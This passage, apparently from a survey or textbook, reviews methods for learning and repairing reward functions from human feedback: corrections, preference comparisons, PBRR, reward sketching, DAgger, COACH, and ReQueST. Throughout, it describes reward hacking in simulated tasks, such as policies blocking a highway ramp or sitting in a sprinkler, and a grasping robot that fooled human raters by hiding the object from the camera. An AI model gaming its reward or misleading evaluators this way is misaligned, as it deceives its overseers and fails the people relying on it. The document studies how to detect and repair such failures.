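Even a robot with all the right features can misinterpret a correction that takes several pushes. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Her first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and her second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own infers that she does not mind squashing the groceries.

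Li and colleagues' method scores the whole sequence of pushes. For each candidate set of weights, the robot adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push and subtracts the effort of pushing. It then compares this total with the highest total that a person with those preferences could have achieved in the same number of pushes. If the bag's shape matters, even the best sequence has to distort it briefly, so the woman's pushes make sense. If it doesn't, her second push was wasted effort. This comparison lets the robot use the second push to reinterpret the first.

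The researchers tested this with nine people, each of whom corrected the two arms in five trials. The robot had to identify the right set of weights from three candidates, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. It was right in 82% of trials when it considered the pushes as a sequence, but in only 31% when it treated each push separately. A third version, which compared the final trajectory with the original, was right in 53%. In a simpler computer task with a single robot, looking only at the final trajectory worked about as well as considering the sequence, because people could fix nearly everything by the end.

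The correct weights were always among the three candidates. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a better assumption about how people give corrections, but not how the method would perform if a feature were missing.

### Asking about what people left out

Pushes reveal only the errors that someone notices. Two papers from 2026 describe robots that look for gaps in what people have taught them. Feature traces repair a missing feature, whereas these robots already have the feature on their list but can learn little from the person's demonstrations about how much it matters.

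Suppose the woman demonstrates the coffee task ten times. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from the laptop varies from 10 cm to 60 cm. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own $\beta_i$, which represents how much attention she paid to it:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big).$$

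If either the weight $\theta_i$ or the attention $\beta_i$ is zero, their product is zero. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them under the same conditions would not show whether the weight or the attention is zero.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either optimise the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance from the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. It uses the new demonstrations to learn about the laptop and the old ones to learn about everything else.

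The researchers tried this with 12 people and a real arm. Participants gave new demonstrations after an explanation of what the robot was unsure about, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or with no guidance. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories, true reward rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.016 after people watched the robot and by 0.018 without guidance.

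The gain was small and depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave equal weight to every feature in both sets, the reward fell by 0.017 even after explanations. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations may therefore have helped mainly because they let the robot weight the demonstrations according to which feature people were attending to. Still, people who only watched the robot often misidentified what it needed to learn. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One who liked watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start afresh.

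The second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces further demonstrations with questions, since the person has already struggled to convey the feature by demonstrating. The robot shows her two trajectories and asks which is better. To choose the pair, it keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair from which it should learn the most. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so the questions tend to test those.

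In simulations, this recovered 13% more reward on average than standard question selection after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, in one setting after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and an explanation of what to look for improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked better together. The researchers told the robot which features were poorly taught, so the study does not show what happens when the robot's own diagnosis is wrong. In the simulations, wrongly flagging a well-taught feature made the robot discard useful information, which it then had to recover from the answers.

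Directing people's attention to one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how strongly the simulated person cared about that feature, but not how she would weigh it against other features. One participant in the human study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not tested when to widen it or whether changing it partway through would confuse people.

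## Repairing a hand-written reward with comparisons

In many tasks, an engineer writes a complete reward by hand, trains a policy on it, watches what goes wrong, edits the reward and trains again. This is slow and takes expertise that a doctor or a traffic planner may not have. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose replacing the editing with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). A person repeatedly picks the better of two runs, and the machine learns from these choices a correction to add to the written reward.

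### What four written rewards leave out

To measure whether a repair works, researchers need tasks where they know both the true reward and the written one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced three such tasks, which simulate traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused these and added a small tomato-watering puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same four.

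In the traffic task, the policy controls autonomous cars that have to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The goal is short journeys for everyone, but the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. Suppose two of 20 cars are waiting to merge. If they merge and everyone drives at 18 metres per second, the average is 18. If they stay on the ramp, the other 18 cars can drive at 20.5, and the average across all 20 is 18.45. The optimised policy therefore stops its cars on the ramp, so their passengers never arrive.

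In the pandemic task, the policy raises, lowers or maintains restrictions on a simulated population each day. The written reward covers health and the economy but omits the political damage restrictions cause, so the optimised policy keeps them strict even when few people are infected. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before intensive-care units had begun to fill.

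In the insulin task, the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The written reward emphasises the cost of treatment, while the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health. A policy optimised for the written reward saves money on insulin but lets the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues originally used health risk as the written reward and cost as the true reward, because a poorer patient might choose the cheapest treatment. Which reward is "misspecified" depends on whose preferences the researchers take as the truth.

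In the tomato task, a robot moves around a grid watering plants. One square contains a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered to the robot, and the hand-written reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. The optimised policy goes to that square and stays there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the same exploit with a bucket.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the true reward of three policies in each task. The base policy is a reasonable starting point, such as a standard model of how people drive.

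| Task | What the written reward leaves out | Base policy | Optimised for the written reward | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Time spent stuck on the ramp | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | Health risk beyond what it costs | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | Whether the plants are really watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

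In all four tasks, optimising the written reward gave worse results than using the base policy, even though the written and true rewards were correlated under the base policy. Average speed is a fair guide to journey times when people drive normally, because drivers rarely stop permanently on a ramp. The correlation breaks down when optimisation takes the policy into situations that normal driving never reaches.

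One remedy is to keep the reward and penalise the policy for straying from the situations the base policy visits. With the best penalty they found, Laidlaw and colleagues achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic task and 86% in the insulin task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. They needed the true reward to identify that penalty. If the base policy is poor, a penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking also keeps the new policy poor.

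### A correction added to the written reward

PBRR changes the reward itself. It writes the true reward as the written one plus a correction $g$, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state:

$$r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Any true reward can be written in this form. The hope is that $g$ is simpler than a whole reward and takes fewer comparisons to learn. In the traffic task, $g$ might only have to penalise cars for standing on the ramp.

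In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then samples equal numbers of runs from this policy and a reference policy. A person compares every run from one policy with every run from the other, and a neural network learns $g$ from all the comparisons collected so far. The reference policy can be mediocre. In the pandemic task it imitated restrictions that real governments had used, and in the tomato task it watered only a few of the plants.

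The network learns $g$ by minimising a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}^{-}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison adds $-\log P$ to it, where $P$ is the probability of the person's choice under the corrected reward.

$\mathcal{L}^{+}$ applies to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. It is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2$, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run, so it penalizes changes to either run's total reward.

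$\mathcal{L}^{-}$ applies to pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly. It is the average of $g(\tau)^2$ for the preferred run only, so it does not penalize the network for lowering the other run's score.

### One comparison in numbers

Suppose the written reward gives 5 points to a run in which the cars block the ramp and 3 points to a run in which they merge. A person prefers the merging run. Without a correction, the model gives that choice a probability of 12%, so the preference loss is 2.13. Three corrections would each put the merging run 2 points ahead and raise the probability to 88%. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, they compare as follows.

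| Correction | Blocked run | Merging run | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Lower the blocked run by 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Move each run by 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Raise the merging run by 4 | 5 | 7 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 1.73 |

The preference loss is the same for all three corrections. The penalty makes lowering the blocked run the cheapest.

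Suppose the person also prefers the merging run to a run in which all the traffic crawls, which the written reward scores at 1. The written reward already ranks this pair correctly, and the preference loss is 0.13. Raising the merging run's reward by 2 would reduce the loss to 0.02, but with $\lambda_1$ at 0.1 it would add a penalty of 0.40, so the network makes only a small change.

The comparison is between whole runs, but the correction applies to single steps. If the cars stand on the ramp for 200 steps, a total correction of −4 comes to about −0.02 per step. One comparison doesn't show which steps made a run worse, so the network has to learn this from many runs.

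The researchers set both $\lambda$s to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the written reward ranked correctly. With 100 such pairs, each $\lambda$ is 0.1, as in the example. The penalties shrink as those pairs accumulate, so the network can also raise scores if the comparisons continue to support it.

### Why lowering a score helps

Suppose the coffee robot can choose from four routes. Its written reward gives 10 points to the route over the laptop, 8 to the one behind the chair, 5 to the one along the wall and 4 to the one past the window. The reference policy always goes along the wall.

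The robot first goes over the laptop, and the woman says the wall route is better. If PBRR lowers the laptop route's score to below 5, the route behind the chair has the highest remaining score, so the robot tries that next. If that route is the best one, a single comparison has repaired the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, with 100 routes and pairs chosen at random, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included the laptop route.

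If PBRR instead raised the wall route above 10, the robot would copy the reference policy and never try the chair. Something similar happened in the tomato task when the researchers removed the two penalties. The correction raised the value of the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, and the robot neglected other tomatoes.

The method can also stop too soon. Suppose the route past the window is the best. After the first repair, the robot goes behind the chair, and the woman prefers that to the wall route. The written reward already ranks those two routes correctly, so PBRR changes nothing and the robot never tries the window route.

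### Results in the four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with methods that learn a reward from scratch and with other ways of correcting a hand-written one. After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR's policies earned substantially more true reward than those of every other method in three of the four tasks, and in the traffic task PBRR tied with learning from scratch. By the end, PBRR had matched or beaten every other method in all four tasks, and its policies were better than the reference policies.

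These results came from three independent runs of each method, each with a different random seed. The researchers later added six more, but ran them for fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each rival in at least one round in every task except traffic. This is a lenient test, because every extra round is another chance to find a difference. But no rival was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the comparisons began.

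The competing methods were also unstable, and their policies often got worse as more comparisons came in. In the tomato task, after about 1,800 comparisons, learning from scratch produced a reward function that rewarded entering any square with a tomato. This fit the comparisons, because runs that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred. But the true reward counts only the first visit to a tomato, and the policy stayed on one tomato. Outside a simulator, nobody could measure the true reward to find out which round had produced a good policy.

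PBRR needed a written reward with some information in it. When a random neural network replaced the written reward in the tomato task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance. The quality of the reference policy mattered much less, and even a randomly initialised policy worked about as well as the original reference policies.

The three-part loss suits rewards that are too generous, but PBRR also worked with some that were too harsh. It outperformed the other methods on the insulin task, where the reward penalises expensive treatment that would keep the patient healthy. In a version of the tomato task where the written reward wrongly penalised a third of the tomatoes, PBRR got close to the best possible performance but needed more comparisons.

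The researchers trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, and these did well in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. With much longer training, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This limits the damage but leaves the error in the reward, and a more capable learner might exploit it sooner. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one.

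### Labels from a simulated person

In these experiments, a program rather than a person chose between runs, using the true reward with random mistakes that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers explain that collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much. Each round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At a minute per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take a person 104 hours.

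People could probably make fewer comparisons. The 6,241 pairs come from only 79 runs of each policy, and someone with consistent opinions could rank all 158 runs with about a thousand comparisons.

A bigger difference is that the simulated person is never fooled. In the tomato task, the labels depend on how many plants the robot has really watered. Someone watching through the robot's camera would see watered tomatoes whenever the robot stood in the sprinkler, and might prefer those runs. PBRR would then treat the written reward as correct and protect it from change.

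The researchers tested noisier labels in the tomato task. A small increase in random mistakes made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise, which is enough to lower a labeller's accuracy from 90% to 75%. They did not test the effect of mistakes that most people share.

### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, each for somewhat different conditions from those in the experiments.

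The first is a bound on regret, which is how much true reward the compared policies lose relative to the best policy, added up over $T$ rounds. When the machine knows how its actions affect the world, then with high probability

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \tilde{O}\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W + \kappa\sqrt{d} + BW\sqrt{d}\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $B$ and $W$ are limits on the size of the features and of their true weights, and $\lambda$ is a constant that stabilises the estimate. $\kappa$ is large when some comparisons are so one-sided that their answers carry little information, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The bound on total regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many rounds doubles it and halves the bound on average regret per round. A second theorem gives a similar result for a machine that has to learn how the world responds,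 when there are finitely many states and actions.

Both theorems assume that the true value of a run is a weighted sum of features the machine already has. In the traffic task, those features would have to include something like time spent on the ramp. The bound therefore doesn't apply when the right feature is missing.

The regret bound applies to a different version of PBRR from the one tested on the four tasks. That version tracks which policies could still be the best and checks how informative it would be to compare the current policy with the reference. If another pair of policies would be much more informative, it compares those instead. $C_1$, which is at least 1 in that version, sets how readily it switches. This calculation is intractable with neural networks, so in the four tasks the researchers set $C_1$ to 0 and always compared the current policy with the reference.

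The paper tests the bound on three tiny random problems with six states and three actions each. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, as the theorem allows. But the experiments used a far smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem's, because with the full margin the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

The other guarantee does concern the version with $C_1 = 0$. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This is because each run of a policy that is optimal under the repaired reward scores at least as well under that reward as any run of the reference policy. The person compared all of these runs, and the repaired reward is consistent with every comparison, so the same ranking holds under the true reward.

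The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires that the person makes no mistakes and judges each run by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones. It also requires that the comparisons include every run either policy could produce, that the corrected reward fits all of these comparisons, and that the penalties fade to zero. In the experiments, the labels were noisy and depended on total reward, and PBRR used only a sample of the runs. Even if all the assumptions hold, being at least as good as the reference policy is a weak guarantee when that policy is random.

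### Other ways to use a written reward

Several other methods also start from a written reward, but they ask for different things from the person.

| Method | What the person provides | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| PBRR | Comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy | A written reward that carries some information about the goal |
| Residual reward modelling | Comparisons between runs of the current policy | A written reward that already leads to some progress |
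| Inverse reward design | The written reward and the environment she wrote it for | A written reward that works well in that environment |
| Iterative reward shaping | Marks on bad stretches of behaviour, with reasons | A person who can spot bad behaviour and explain it |

Residual reward modelling, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the method closest to PBRR. It also learns a correction to add to the written reward, but uses only the ordinary preference loss. It collects preferences on the pairs of runs for which its predictions are least certain, all from the current policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that it did well on robot manipulation but poorly in the tomato task. The robot headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Runs that visited more of those three won their comparisons, so the method raised the value of those squares. It got no comparisons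 involving the tomatoes in the other half of the grid, because no run went there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method works in robotics because the written rewards there already bring the robot closer to its goal.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no further feedback. It uses the noisily rational model to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Under this model, the designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in her practice environment serves her true goal.

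Suppose the woman writes the coffee robot's reward herself and leaves out any penalty for crossing the laptop. The robot starts with a 50% probability that she cares about the laptop. If she wrote the reward for a practice kitchen without a laptop, the penalty would have made no difference there, so the probability stays at 50%, and a cautious robot will go around the laptop when it meets one. Now suppose the practice kitchen did have a laptop, and that avoiding it is worth 2 points to her if she cares. With $\beta$ at 1, she would leave out the penalty 12% of the time if she cares and 50% of the time if she doesn't, so the probability that she cares falls to 19%.

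This helps with situations that the designer didn't foresee. But, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, it assumes that her reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in the setting she wrote it for. In the traffic task, the written reward leads to a blocked ramp even in the simulator it was written for. A machine that relied on this assumption would treat the blocked ramp as evidence of what she wanted.

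In a later variant, active inverse reward design, the designer chooses between pairs of reward functions. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* that she would have to know every component of the reward in advance and understand how each affects behaviour.

ITERS corrects a reward using a person's criticism of the agent's behaviour. It pauses training at intervals and shows the user the runs that score highest under the current reward, where reward hacking is likely to appear. The user marks where bad behaviour starts and ends, and can explain the fault by pointing to a feature, an action or a simple rule, such as more than five orders in a week. ITERS then generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch that keep whatever the user named and randomise the rest. A network learns from these to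 recognise the fault, and ITERS subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the fault appears. The penalty grows if the user marks the same fault again.

In one test, a robot on a small grid gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for every step forward but nothing for turning, so it spun on the spot. After three marks on average, the penalty for spinning was strong enough for the robot to learn to reach the goal. A stock-ordering task with no charge for deliveries took about four marks. A highway task in which the car changed lanes too often took 123, because the fault could occur in many more ways.

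These numbers are far below PBRR's hundreds or thousands of comparisons, but the tasks were different and each mark carries more information. The user marks when the fault occurred and gives a reason that describes it, while PBRR has to infer both from whole runs. ITERS also depends on the penalty's weight, which Gajcin and colleagues set by hand for each task. On the grid, doubling the best weight slowed learning, perhaps because the robot was then heavily penalized for everything it did. The simulated user always marked the right stretch and gave the right reason, and the researchers left a study with real people for future work.

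## Sketched rewards and repeated feedback on a learner's own mistakes

A sketched reward curve records when a run went wrong, whereas a machine given only a comparison has to infer this. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, used such curves to train robots. The height of the curve at each moment shows how close the robot is to completing its task. The video moves with the annotator's cursor, so she can go back over a difficult stretch. She can label hundreds of frames a minute.

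The DeepMind researchers used a robot arm that handled blocks and cloth in a small basket. For the hardest task, stacking a green block on a red one, annotators sketched rewards for 1,201 recordings. A reward model trained on those sketches then scored all 37,900 recordings of the arm handling blocks, most of which had no sketches. The policy learned through batch reinforcement learning, which means it used only these stored recordings and did not move the robot during training.

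### Two rules for reading a sketch

Annotators largely agreed on which of two moments in a recording was better, but they used the scale differently, so one person's 0.5 might be another's 0.7. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to follow two rules rather than to reproduce the height of the curve.

The first concerns order. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same recording, the reward model $r$ should put it at least 0.1 above. Otherwise it pays a penalty:

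$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_{\text{low}}) - r(x_{\text{high}}) + 0.1\}.$$

The second rule concerns success. Annotators draw the curve near the top of the scale only when the robot has achieved its goal. A frame with a sketched value $s(x)$ above 0.85 counts as a success and should get a reward of at least 0.9, while any other frame should get at most 0.7:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85,\\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85. \end{cases}$$

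The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$. Suppose a robot has to lift a block, and the sketch and the reward model score three frames as follows.

| Frame | Sketch | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper beside the block | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gripper holding the block | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Block in the air | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The model ranks the first two frames in the wrong order, which gives a penalty of 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.15. Its score for the successful frame is 0.1 too low, which gives a penalty of 1.0 after multiplying by 10. Both penalties would not have changed if another annotator had drawn 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90.

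The method suits tasks where people can reliably tell which of two moments is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to sketch tasks where speed matters or where the movement repeats, as in walking. A walking robot looks much the same at the end of a stride as it did at the start.

### False high rewards

The first reward models were trained on too few situations, and policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", high rewards for unwanted behaviour. To correct a delusion, an annotator sketched rewards for some of the recordings where it appeared. The researchers then retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy. They usually repeated this two or three times per task before they were satisfied with the reward model's predictions.

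Suppose a policy learns to wedge the block against the side of the basket, and the reward model gives this 0.95, as if the block were in the air. The annotator draws the curve at 0.3. The success rule alone adds a penalty of 10 × (0.95 − 0.7) = 2.5 for each such frame, more than double the total in the earlier example.

In the stacking task, the first policy picked up the green block but dropped it, the second tried to place it on the red one, and the third succeeded. Each round also added new recordings to the training data, so better rewards may not explain all of the progress. The final policies had the following success rates on the real robot.

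| Task | Familiar blocks | Less familiar blocks and positions | Green objects never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the green block | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Stacking green on red | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a difference of one or two successes means little. A separate policy lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials.

People can also give corrections while the policy is still learning. In another experiment, a robot learned to plug a USB key into a computer, starting with 100 sketched demonstrations. An annotator added about 65 more sketches as the robot practised, and within eight hours the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time.

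### Why feedback has to follow the learner

Cabi and colleagues did not test what would happen without the later rounds of sketches. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran such a test, with comparisons instead of sketches, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method trains a policy and a reward model at the same time, while people keep comparing new one- or two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. In one variant, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning.

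This variant performed poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same volley could go on forever. A program had supplied the comparisons using the game's true reward, so human error did not cause this. The policy had moved into situations that the early clips did not cover, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

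Christiano and colleagues therefore spread the comparisons over the whole of training, asking for fewer per hour as training went on. Human labels were often slightly less useful than the program's. The researchers suggest one reason is that people worked irregular hours, which may have concentrated too many labels on a few situations. Companies that train chatbots also retrain their reward models on fresh comparisons.

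An older result about imitation shows how quickly such errors can build up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that learns to copy an expert. In the situations the expert visits, it chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$. If each of the $T$ steps in a run costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

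$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost.

Suppose the coffee robot copies a waiter's route and makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10 units of extra cost on a trip of 100 steps, and 40 on a trip of 200. It grows with the square of the trip's length because one mistake can spoil every later step. The waiter never strayed from his route, so his demonstrations don't show how to return to it. On the 100-step trip, the robot has about a 10% chance of making a mistake, and on average half the trip remains when it does. If it never gets back to the route, it averages about five bad steps per trip.

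Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot follows its own policy, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds. If a wrong turn adds at most three steps and $\epsilon_N$ is 0.1%, the middle term is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200. The last term does not grow with trip length.

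This guarantee depends on mistakes being reversible. If the robot drops the cup, the expert cannot recover it either, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. It also depends on the hypothesis space. If no available policy can copy the expert, perhaps because the robot's camera cannot see the laptop, $\epsilon_N$ stays high however many rounds he corrects. The number of rounds the theorem requires grows roughly with $uT$, which is 300 in this example, while Cabi and colleagues' experiments used two or three.

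The theorem is about copying actions, so it gives no guarantee for reward models. Reward models have a similar problem, and optimisation makes it worse because an optimised policy tends to find the situations where the reward model's scores are too high.

World models also drift away from their training data. A world model usually predicts many steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its errors accumulate. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes an extension of DAgger called Data as Demonstrator, which adds the model's predictions to its training data so that the model can learn to correct them. The recorded outcomes serve as the correct answers, so a person doesn't have to judge each prediction.

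### People judge against what they have just seen

Another difficulty with repeated feedback is that people's standards change as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where they asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, people gave a score from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

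The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it walked straight across the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third run it always took the detour. People who had watched it cross the green squares gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8. Those who had seen it take the detour gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

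MacGlashan and colleagues propose treating such feedback as an estimate of the advantage

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the learner's expected future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected future reward if it follows that policy throughout. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 5 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −5 for one that usually takes the best route.

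The detour has zero advantage for a dog that always takes it, yet people punished that dog. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people judge actions relative to the learner's current behaviour than it is for this particular formula.

An earlier method, TAMER, assumes that people's standards are fixed. It estimates the score a person would give each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used a small wheeled robot to demonstrate how this assumption can cause errors. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one more reward for doing so, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still.

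Their own method, COACH, uses feedback $f$ to change the policy's parameters directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}.$$

Positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Using COACH, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that required combining skills. The researcher was an expert trainer who knew how the algorithm worked, and may have got better results than most people would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learn directly from images in the video game Minecraft.

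Annotators' standards could also change in later rounds of sketching. An annotator might draw a loose grip at 0.6 while most attempts fail, then at 0.3 once firm grips are common. Cabi and colleagues' ranking rule limits this effect because it only compares frames from the same recording. A reward model trained to reproduce the sketched values would learn from both standards.

### A grasp that only looked like one

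More feedback doesn't help when the people giving it cannot see the error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people comparing video clips of it.

Ngo and colleagues cite this as a case of reward hacking under human feedback. It differs from the delusions that annotators corrected by sketching, which were obvious to anyone watching the recording. Here the reward model had correctly learned what people preferred on screen, so more clips from the same camera would probably have strengthened the behaviour.

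OpenAI could fix the problem only after someone discovered that the grasp was fake. It added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This helped people notice the error, which is one of the conditions for a repair.

### Sketching behaviour that never happened

Learning from mistakes can also do harm when the learner has to make them in the real world. ReQueST, a method from 2020, has people judge imagined behaviour instead. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it in a simulated 3D arena, where an agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge.

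The researchers first asked 20 people to explore the arena safely for eight hours each, then trained a world model on the recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. They used the model to generate videos of imagined trips. Another worker sketched a reward curve for each of 500 of these videos, raising it as the agent approached an apple and dropping it to the bottom when the agent was near the edge.

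After training a reward model on these sketches, the researchers searched for imagined trips that it scored very high or very low and collected 200 more sketches on them. This can expose a false high reward before any agent exploits it in the arena. All the sketches took ten hours, compared with 160 hours of exploration to train the world model.

The finished agent plans with both models. It imagines 128 random sequences of 100 actions, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first 50 actions, then plans again. On average it collected two of the three apples, while a random agent collected one. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the only falls were by people exploring the arena. When the researchers removed the recordings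 of unsafe behaviour and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the sketches, which penalised going near the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

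The agent did worse when the reward sketches were less detailed. When people only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, it barely managed to collect one apple consistently. It ate an apple in only about 10 of the first 500 imagined trips, so people had few good moments to label.

### How a poor world model spoils the correction

The imagined videos were often blurry. Apples faded in and out of view, and on longer trips the scene could break down into patches of colour. Rahtz and colleagues told the workers to sketch a reward of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a partly transparent apple as absent if they were unsure.

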